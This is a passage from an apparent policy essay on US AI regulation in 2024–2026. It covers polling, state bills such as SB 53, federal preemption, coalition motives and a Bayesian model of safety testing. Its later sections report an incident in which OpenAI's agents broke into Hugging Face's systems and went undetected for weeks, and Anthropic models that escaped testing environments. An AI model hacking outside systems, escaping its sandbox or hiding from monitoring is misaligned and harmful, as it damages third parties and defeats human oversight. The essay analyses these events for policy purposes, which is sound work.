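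Data centers mattered more. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, though the economy was the top issue overall, followed by the state of democracy. Voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data center in their community. The two pollsters' results are compatible, since a voter can call many things a major factor but name only one as the most important.

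Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centers. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas among the places that voted for restrictions. But people who oppose a data center may be thinking of their electricity bill or water supply, so these results are weak evidence of support for testing AI models. Most Republicans in the CBS exit polls opposed a local data center but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates, which suggests that their party's politicians could ignore their opposition without losing many votes.

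Opinion on data centers has also changed quickly. Between Annenberg's surveys in early 2026 and the summer, opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61% overall and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

### What people think after hearing both sides

Pollsters can reduce respondents' ignorance by informing them before asking for their opinions. In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against several proposals. Experts on each side had checked the material. Of the respondents, 31% had previously heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI (Program for Public Consultation, 2025).

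CISSM, the university's center for security studies, reports that 74% of participants favored an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it, down from 81% the year before. Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives almost identical support among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%). The parties differed more in a May 2026 poll that asked whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. About 60% of Democrats said yes and about 60% of Republicans preferred to act independently, according to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026). The briefing participants received in the treaty survey may have brought the parties together, or Republicans may dislike autonomous weapons more than they dislike international agreements.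 Testing this would require asking the same question of people who had not been briefed.

The Maryland participants read arguments but did not have to reach a decision together. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a way to involve many people in such decisions. An AI agent interviews each person and then represents them in a discussion with other agents, while another agent drafts the policy.

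Before recruiting anyone, the researchers tried this with simulated people, whose agents had to write a policy on governing swarms of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents had agreed by the earliest point when they could stop. The researchers wanted to study real disagreement, so they had the agents divide a budget among four priorities. When the topic was privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. More money for one priority meant less for another, and the results varied more than before.

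The researchers then had 746 people try three methods of setting a budget. In one, they joined the discussion themselves. In another, an agent represented them, and in the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. People were most satisfied when they took part themselves and least satisfied with the single system. Representation by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between those two methods and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

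The study also shows how such a process could go wrong. In the trials with simulated people, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence. When the real participants joined a discussion, everyone else in it was an AI agent, so Anthis and colleagues provide evidence that people may accept being consulted this way, but not that Democrats and Republicans would agree after talking to each other.

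### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

Party leaders can change how voters see a policy, and a few studies have varied how they present AI policies to the public. Verasight told half its respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed the stock transfer, and told the rest only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it. Chance could produce a gap of this size between two samples of about 850. The average could also hide larger, opposite effects within each party. If his name raised support by 10 points among Democrats and lowered it by 20 among an equal number of Republicans, overall support would fall by 5 points.

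The reasons people hear can also affect which policies they support. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which a positive message about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. Battiston and colleagues conclude from their experiment that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people. This may discourage politicians from making AI a party issue, but it could also make it hard for supporters of regulation to organize if it became one.

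The Institute for Family Studies found that Harris voters were more supportive of safety tests when the question did not describe them as a White House policy. The questions also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of mentioning the White House, but the result is consistent with a change in whom people trust. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Democrats thus favor regulation more than Republicans do, but have less confidence in the people who would carry it out. A power to block releases might lose Republican support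 and gain Democratic support after a change of president, even if the law stayed the same.

The parties' views on AI are still less settled than their views on most issues. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various policies better than Trump, AI regulation drew the highest share of "about the same" answers, at 24%, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) also found that the gap between the parties narrowed between 2022 and 2023, as support for government regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. But The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties' voters, who had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, have since diverged, with Republicans becoming more favorable and Democrats less so.

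Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Similar shares of both parties wanted to start regulating AI immediately and to require risk assessments for some products. The parties disagreed about the form of regulation, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government rules. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or self-regulation. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, so the exact figures are uncertain.

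Jacobson and colleagues also examined the debates behind four state laws and identified four things that can set off a party dispute: how legislators define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who campaigns for or against it, and which existing area of policy it falls into. In Idaho in 2019, a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that there was any racial bias. After the Republican sponsor dropped the requirement but kept a duty to make the software's documents public, the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

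Bipartisan support weakened in Illinois. In 2019, both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants if AI would analyze their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, legislators considered making some of these employers report applicants' race to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against the proposed requirement, even though it had no enforcement provisions. In Colorado, a law on discrimination by insurers' software passed on a party-line vote in 2021.

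Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted weak rules as a first step toward stronger ones, while Republicans may have accepted them to prevent stronger ones. The two parties would then have had incompatible expectations about what the weak rules would lead to, like the supporters of the slowing-or-speeding rule.

A poll in Illinois in 2019 could have found real agreement on notifying applicants without predicting the dispute over race. Current polls likewise show that most Democrats, independents and Republicans have reached a similar conclusion about regulating AI, but they cannot show whether Republicans would still want compulsory testing if their party's leaders campaigned against it, or whether Democrats would if a Republican president ran the tests.

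## Whether coalitions for AI regulation rest on interest or principle

If Republican leaders campaigned against compulsory testing, some Republicans who support it would stop doing so and others would not. Three questions help to distinguish members of a real coalition who support a rule on principle from those who support it only because it suits them. What reasons do they give? Do they still support the rule once they have the power to do without it, as Rawls's power-shift test requires? Do they accept it when it puts them at a disadvantage?

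Stated reasons are the weakest evidence of people's motives, since a company that wants to weaken a rival will talk about safety. How people use power and what they do against their own interests are better evidence.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it because they feared what such models might do. Elon Musk supported it too, although it could have covered his own company, xAI. Anthropic won some amendments and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make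 such rules. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept disclosure and whistleblower protection but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the duty of care. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI was pleased that California had "created a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025). OpenAI thus praised the state law partly because it might fit well with a national one.

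Democrats governed California throughout, so the two bills are little evidence of what anyone would do after a shift in power. There is more evidence of how supporters of regulation act when their principles conflict with their interests. Musk had backed the stricter bill, but xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls "barebones". Musk's concern about catastrophe has evidently not led the company to disclose as much as its competitors do. Anthropic looks more consistent. In June 2026 it urged Congress not to block state laws without setting federal standards, and asked for compulsory independent tests of the most powerful models. The Star's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) points out that the company needed President Trump's support for its goals in Washington, and Trump wanted Congress to override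 the states.

### The Senate's vote against a moratorium

A budget bill that the House passed in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who led the effort with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, said the moratorium could let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. Republican governors objected to Washington taking power from the states, while Democrats wanted to keep consumer protections. In Sunstein's terms, the senators agreed on a very particular outcome, which was to delete one provision.

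The vote count overstates how much they agreed. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. By November, Republicans were trying to revive the moratorium, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The July vote had not committed anyone beyond that one bill, and a shift in power does not explain the revival, because Republicans already controlled the White House and both chambers in July.

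State lawmakers have opposed pre-emption more consistently. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. They were defending both a principle and their own authority, and it is hard to separate the two. The case of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who signed the letter, is a better test of motive. In February, the administration wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader to oppose Fiefia's transparency bill, which then died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back. But he also says the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026), which someone who only wanted to protect state power would be unlikely to say.

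### The statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely, and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Other signatories included the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

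The statement's preamble mentions unemployment, lost liberties, threats to dignity and national security, and human extinction, so each signatory could find a reason to sign. Hinton and Bengio mainly fear a loss of control, while Bannon has attacked technology executives for threatening workers and for wanting to remake human beings. Each side could support the ban while rejecting the other's reasons for it.

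Most of these people gave up very little by signing, because few of them build AI or hold office. No head of a leading AI company signed. A signatory who entered government might decide that superintelligence would be safe in the hands of her own side. Enforcing a ban would also mean giving officials considerable power to inspect data centers. Bannon has not had to decide whether to trust a Democratic administration with that power, nor has Rice had to decide whether to trust Trump's.

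### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 has only seven signatories, but they are powerful. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, an Associated Press report, lists Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that reads the auditor's reports.

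Trump said the same day that he would not support "guardrails" on AI and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. According to the accord, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Trump can therefore treat the accord as a substitute for a law even if Amodei treats it as an early draft of one.

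The accord gives little evidence of what either side would sacrifice, because some of the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, and nobody can fine them for stopping. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including to make models safer. His colleague Robin Jia is skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents.

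Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and three other companies had made similar promises to President Biden in July 2023. Experts said at the time that the promises reflected what the companies already did, according to The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023). Signing under presidents of both parties does not settle whether the companies pass the power-shift test, because their other conduct changed. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Axios (2025) observed that leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting growth and competition with China. By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules under the same president, so a wish to please the White House cannot explain both changes.

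### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, offered a simple model of coalitions that combine principle and interest. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed the legal shops that competed with them. The Baptists gave politicians an argument to repeat in public, and the bootleggers could quietly reward the politicians who repeated it. Yandle thought regulation lasted longest when it had both kinds of supporter.

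The model predicts that a bootlegger will care more about the form of a rule than about its purpose. He would oppose a campaign that persuaded people to stop drinking, even though the Baptists would prefer it to a Sunday ban. A company in his position would support safety laws that hurt its rivals and resist equally good laws that didn't.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation and blamed it for state rules that he said damaged start-ups. SB 53 does not fit this accusation well, because a company trying to keep newcomers out of the market would want rules that burden start-ups, and the law's main duties fall only on large developers. OpenAI also wants national requirements to cover a small group of well-funded laboratories and spare start-ups, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias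 para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

A law requiring safety tests could help Anthropic against rivals of its own size. If Anthropic spent $50 million a year on tests that a competitor skipped, a law that made both companies spend the money would remove the competitor's advantage. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it endorsed SB 53, saying that without the law companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. That reason is partly self-interested, but someone who cared only about safety would want the same law for the same reason.

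Critics have a stronger case when they suspect companies of supporting mild laws to prevent strict ones. In September 2026 OpenAI backed SB 813, California's voluntary audit law. On the same day its head of global affairs called for mandatory national requirements but did not commit the company to a particular federal bill (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its AI agents had recently broken into other organizations' computers. The company said a jump in AI capabilities had made it reconsider bills it had not previously endorsed (quoted in The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

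Some of the laws OpenAI supports would cost it money. It backed a California bill requiring independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, and it lists Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits, and New York's RAISE Act among the state laws it favors. Yet its president, Greg Brockman, personally helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that set out in 2025 to keep the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, out of Congress. OpenAI's support for such laws may be sincere, but it is recent, and the company has not yet had to defend a law that seriously hurt it.

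Auditors match Yandle's bootleggers more closely than AI companies do. Compulsory audits guarantee auditors customers, whether or not the audits make anyone safer. Audits could still be a good idea, since a rule can enrich some of its supporters and still achieve what the others hope for.

### Trading federal rules for state laws

Many technology companies most want a single set of rules from Congress. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complains that some states require age verification while restricting the personal information companies could use for it. His association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption,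 which the association simply assumes would follow.

After the 99 to 1 vote, supporters of pre-emption had to offer something in return. An ordinary bill normally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that any successful bill will need both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

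| Date | Proposal | What states would lose | What federal law would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium | Enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | No comparable rules |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Disclosure, incident reporting, licensed auditors and $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing center |
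| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Similar rules, plus a power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | More incident reporting, and audits of AI that helps to build AI |

Industry, labor and civil-society groups all objected to the June draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Issue One's *Concerning New AI Bill Would Harm Our Children and Democracy* calls it a "free pass" for AI companies. Bullock explains that courts would probably have read the draft's pre-emption clause broadly, so it could have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps several states' rules on chatbots for children. The FRONTIER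 Act, introduced on 23 July, expressly protects state laws on minors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomes the improvement but objects to the remaining pre-emption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

The drafters tried to satisfy both camps with the power to suspend a model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a provisional order that lasts 45 days and a final one that lasts 90 unless officials make a fresh finding. These orders would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. People who fear catastrophe get a power to stop a release, while those who fear arbitrary government get a hearing, access to a court and an end to improvised bans.

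Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Sixteen days after the election, Trahan proposed turning the pre-emption clause into a floor that states may exceed, like the federal minimum wage. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

Pre-emption therefore fails the power-shift test, at least for Trahan. She accepted it while her party was in the minority and withdrew most of it once her party had won. She broke no promise, because the bill had not passed, and the summer's incidents may also have changed her mind. Disclosure, audits and incident reporting stayed in every version, so she seems to value them for their own sake and to have accepted pre-emption in order to get them. Obernolte's position is less clear, since he might object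 to the new audits as well as to the loss of pre-emption. The bargain as a whole resembles a modus vivendi in Gaus's sense, since its terms changed with the balance of power.

Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective" than the floor. If a state required developers to publish every incident report within a week, open-government campaigners would call that more protective than confidential reporting, while security officials might say it helped attackers. At the start of December, Trahan had not released the full text, and neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, expected a comprehensive law within a year.

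### Whether modest rules lead to stronger ones

The events after SB 53 are the best evidence that modest rules lead to stronger ones. New York enacted similar requirements within three months, and Illinois added mandatory audits the next summer. The Great American AI Act copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word and proposed a federal agency with power to write detailed rules. The FRONTIER Act then added the power to suspend a model. SB 53 may have made each step easier by giving drafters a text that companies had already accepted. But Mythos and the hacking incidents happened in the same period, and legislators might have responded to them even without SB 53.

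Bullock also argues for starting with modest federal rules. He expects that serious regulation may become necessary within ten years, or perhaps two, and that only the federal government could carry it out. He adds that an agency cannot acquire the expertise in a few months. A law that required only disclosure and audits would still give officials time to learn. They could also require a minimum quality of disclosure, which California cannot do under SB 53. This is a good argument for creating the agency, but the agency would not need pre-emption.

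Bullock nevertheless thought the June draft, as written, would do more harm than good. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and he expects them to pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. Pre-emption could keep the country on a 2026 framework indefinitely. The draft's three-year limit offers some protection, but Congress could extend it, and Fiefia calls three years "a lifetime in AI".

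The choice depends on forecasts about politics. Suppose Ann values the existing state laws at 3, a modest federal law at 5 and a strong law at 10. If Congress pre-empts the states and never improves its own law, she gets 5. If Congress does nothing, she gets 10 if the states pass a strong law, which has probability $q$, and 3 otherwise. Her expected value is then $3+7q$, so she should accept the deal only if $q$ is below about 29%. If a new federal agency gave Congress a 20% chance of moving to a strong law, the deal would be worth 6 to her, and the threshold would rise to about 43%. The November elections probably raised $q$ for people like Ann, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments. If the federal law were only a floor, she would not have to choose, but companies would get much less of the uniformity they want.

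Pre-emption is a much clearer obstacle to stronger rules than a law's modest requirements are. SB 53 did not stop Illinois from requiring audits, but a national law with the same contents and the FRONTIER Act's original pre-emption clause would have. Voluntary promises could also obstruct a law by persuading voters that someone has dealt with the problem. When the companies made their promises in 2023, Biden said he would work with both parties on legislation, and more than three years later Congress has not enacted a general law on AI safety. This is only weak evidence that the promises delayed a law, because Congress might have been just as slow without them.

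### A verdict on each coalition

The coalition behind SB 53 comes closest to resting on principle. Wiener and the safety campaigners supported the bill although it gave them much less than they had asked for, and Anthropic has defended state laws against a president whose help it needs. OpenAI first supported it in the hope of federal harmonization, but its support may be becoming firmer. A good test would be whether these companies would still defend SB 53 if Congress offered to override it without putting another law in its place.

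The Senate majority of July 2025 was a coalition against one provision. Some members believed in state authority, some wanted to protect children or artists, and at least one had merely accepted defeat. They never agreed on enough to support a law.

The signatories of the superintelligence statement probably mean what they say, because most of them had little to gain by signing. Their stated reasons are principled, but their coalition is otherwise untested and could easily divide over who would enforce the ban.

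Self-interest explains most of the White House accord. Trump avoided legislation, and the companies gained presidential approval for steps they were largely taking anyway. Amodei may have signed out of genuine concern, but signing may have required almost no sacrifice from Anthropic. The accord might last for years because a company would gain little by leaving an agreement that requires so little of it.

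## How such agreements hold when risk estimates diverge further

An agreement that requires more of its members than the White House accord does can break up in several ways. Power can shift so some members no longer need the others, as happened when Democrats won Congress in November 2026. Interests can also shift. A developer that supported compulsory testing while it was ahead may find the delay intolerable once its rivals catch up. Or new evidence can change what members believe while their power and interests stay the same. Stix and Maas mainly feared this last change when they warned that such agreements may be brittle.

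An agreement passes Rawls's power-shift test if people would keep it after becoming strong enough to do without it. A similar test for new evidence would require every supporter to still prefer the rule to having no rule after any result that at least one of them considers reasonably likely. Failing the evidence test is less disgraceful, because it is sensible to abandon a testing rule when the tests have proved useless, while someone who abandons toleration after winning power never believed in it. The evidence test therefore helps predict how long an agreement will last, but it doesn't show whether the members are sincere.

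Ann and Ben's agreement on testing could break down if their estimates moved further apart. When safeguards worked perfectly, the test was worth having only for people whose estimate was between about 1.2% and 50%. Suppose the developer trains a second model so similar to the first that both carry over their estimates from the first test. If the first model failed, Ann starts at 79.4%, and no single result would persuade her to drop the safeguards. If it passed, Ben starts at 0.2%, and no single result would persuade him to add them. Either way, one of them no longer needs the second test for their own decision, though both might still want it in order to influence the other. A duty to report incidents holds up better, because it burdens Ben very little if he is right and few incidents occur.

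### Agreement on the test but not on the response

Evidence can also divide people over the very model they have just tested. In the original example, safeguards cost 10 units and prevented all 100 units of harm, so Ann and Ben agreed on what to do after either result. Suppose instead that the safeguards turn out to stop only 70% of the harm, and that halting the release would prevent all of it at a cost of 30. The model fails the test, which leaves Ben at 15.5% and Ann at 79.4%. Their expected losses are:

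| | Ben | Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 15.5 | 79.4 |
| Release with safeguards | 14.7 | 33.8 |
| Halt the release | 30 | 30 |

Ben's 14.7 is the sum of 10 for the safeguards and 4.7 for a 15.5% chance of the remaining 30 units of harm. He would add safeguards, and Ann would halt. They accepted the same test and result, and they value every outcome identically. They differ only because Ann's estimate is now above the range, about 14% to 67%, in which safeguards are the best choice. If the model had passed, both would have released it without safeguards.

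Ann and Ben both still prefer safeguards to an unprotected release. If a legislature required safeguards, Ann would expect to lose 3.8 more than under a halt. If it required a halt, Ben would expect to lose 15.3 more than under safeguards. Safeguards are therefore the obvious compromise, but Ben only narrowly supports them. He would rather release the model without them if they stopped less than about 64% of the harm.

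More evidence could bring him closer to Ann. If the model failed a second test and then a third, and the tests' errors were independent, his estimate would rise to 62% and then 94%, and he would want to halt as well. This assumes he continues to trust the tests.

### Disagreement about what the evidence means

If Ben had initially thought there was a 20% chance that the test was broken and flagged every model, one failure would have raised his risk estimate from 2% to only 6.3%. A second would have raised it to 7.7%, its highest point, which is still too low for him to add safeguards. Further failures would have lowered it, to 4.7% after ten in a row, because a working test would probably have passed even a dangerous model at least once.

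Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, describe a similar reaction to the results of nuclear weapons inspections. Inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites may think they have proof of a secret program. If they find it everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments.

People who see the same evidence will eventually agree, however far apart they start, if everyone knows how likely each observation would be under each possible state of the world. Economists often assume that people will reach this agreement, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that they can fail to if they are even slightly unsure about those likelihoods.

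Their simplest example can be applied to AI testing. One researcher initially sees a one-third chance that a model is dangerous, and another sees a two-thirds chance. The first expects a working test to flag a dangerous model in 90% of runs and a safe one in 10%. The second expects 88% and 12%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the test reveals nothing about whether the model is dangerous. After an enormous number of runs, the test has flagged the model in 90% of them. The first researcher becomes almost certain that the model is dangerous. The second expected 88% and, after so many runs, can't attribute the difference to chance, so he or she concludes that the test reveals nothing and stays at two-thirds. If the share had settled at 88%, the second would have become almost certain that the model is dangerous, and the first would have stayed at one-third.

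Before seeing any results, each researcher is nearly sure that they will learn the truth and that the other will not. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), which summarizes the example, adds that their final beliefs differ whatever sequence of results they see.

The theorem describes beliefs after unlimited evidence, which no regulator will have. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that two people who are only slightly unsure how to read the evidence can hold very similar beliefs for a long time before they diverge. Whether they diverge at all depends on how much probability they give to surprising results. The simpler, practical danger for AI policy is that people already disagree widely about what a failed test or an accident indicates, so their beliefs can remain different from the first result onward.

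### How people read the attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people with very different expectations of AI had to interpret the same event. By the end of August they could also read the same two reports, one from OpenAI and one from the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI safety researchers largely saw a crisis for alignment, which these researchers expect to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan present their own view as a middle ground between the safety researchers and the cybersecurity community. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Silicon Prairies, 2026) quotes Nate Soares calling the attack "GPT's first felony". Dean Ball, by then an OpenAI vice president, was troubled that the agents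 had gone undetected for weeks, but he worried more that criminals would soon deploy such swarms deliberately.

Silicon Prairies compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's program that was meant to measure the internet but disabled about a tenth of it. The worm prompted institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks, so on this view people should expect such accidents and even welcome them. This is reasonable for accidents of that size, but the chance to learn from an accident will not reassure someone who expects a later one to be unsurvivable.

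Others blamed the company. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argues that describing the agents as a civilization or a conspiracy distracts from the people at OpenAI, who had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the models' behavior may end up giving OpenAI its defense.

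John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Hindustan Times that the attack was mainly a public-relations story (*‘Primarily a PR story’*). He says OpenAI has advertised the danger of its products since 2019 to make them look powerful and worth investing in. His reasoning resembles Ben's suspicion of a broken test, since a more alarming announcement from OpenAI makes him trust the company less. That is a fair response to OpenAI's first statement, but it is harder to maintain against METR, which took no payment for its assessment, although OpenAI controlled what METR's researchers could see. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, was still skeptical in late October, arguing that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that they had simply followed a logical path to an outside server.

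Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to accept the implications of the attack. Its author and Higgins disagree mostly about what those implications are, and neither denies that the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

### What they wanted done

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement does not mention the attack, so the signatures are only weak evidence of how the attack affected opinion.

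The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories' reasons differed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved.

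Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the statement's wording because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. This makes the statement an incompletely theorized agreement, but it is also incompletely specified, so Sawyer and Mowshowitz could both want a brake to exist and still disagree every time someone proposed using it. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman said developers might have to slow down while society prepared.

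People outside the companies made more concrete demands. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted the complete attack records and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defense. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that dozens of public-interest groups asked Congress to investigate, and that Jay Obernolte used the attack to argue for giving more resources to CAISI, the government's testing center. Lori Trahan urged Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act after Anthropic reported that its models had also broken out of testing environments and gained access to other systems three times. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, wanted enforceable standards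 to replace voluntary ones.

By November, members of Congress had proposed a wide range of responses. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) is the source for most of those in the table, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* is the source for the American AI Security Act.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Response to dangerous AI |
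|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Developers and operators are liable for hacking by their agents |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Developers must be able to shut systems down, and the government can order them to after certain catastrophic incidents |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | The National Security Agency reviews models before release |
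| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | The government can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Advanced AI development stops until a new safety agency exists |

A senator who sees the attack as ordinary corporate negligence can vote for liability, which Josh Hawley summarized as "if you break it, you pay for it". But compensation is no use to someone who fears extinction, because no one would survive to sue. Even senators who shared Hawley's alarm had other concerns, and *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators at his hearing on 30 September were divided over whether slowing AI down would let China take the lead.

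### Whether support for testing and reporting held

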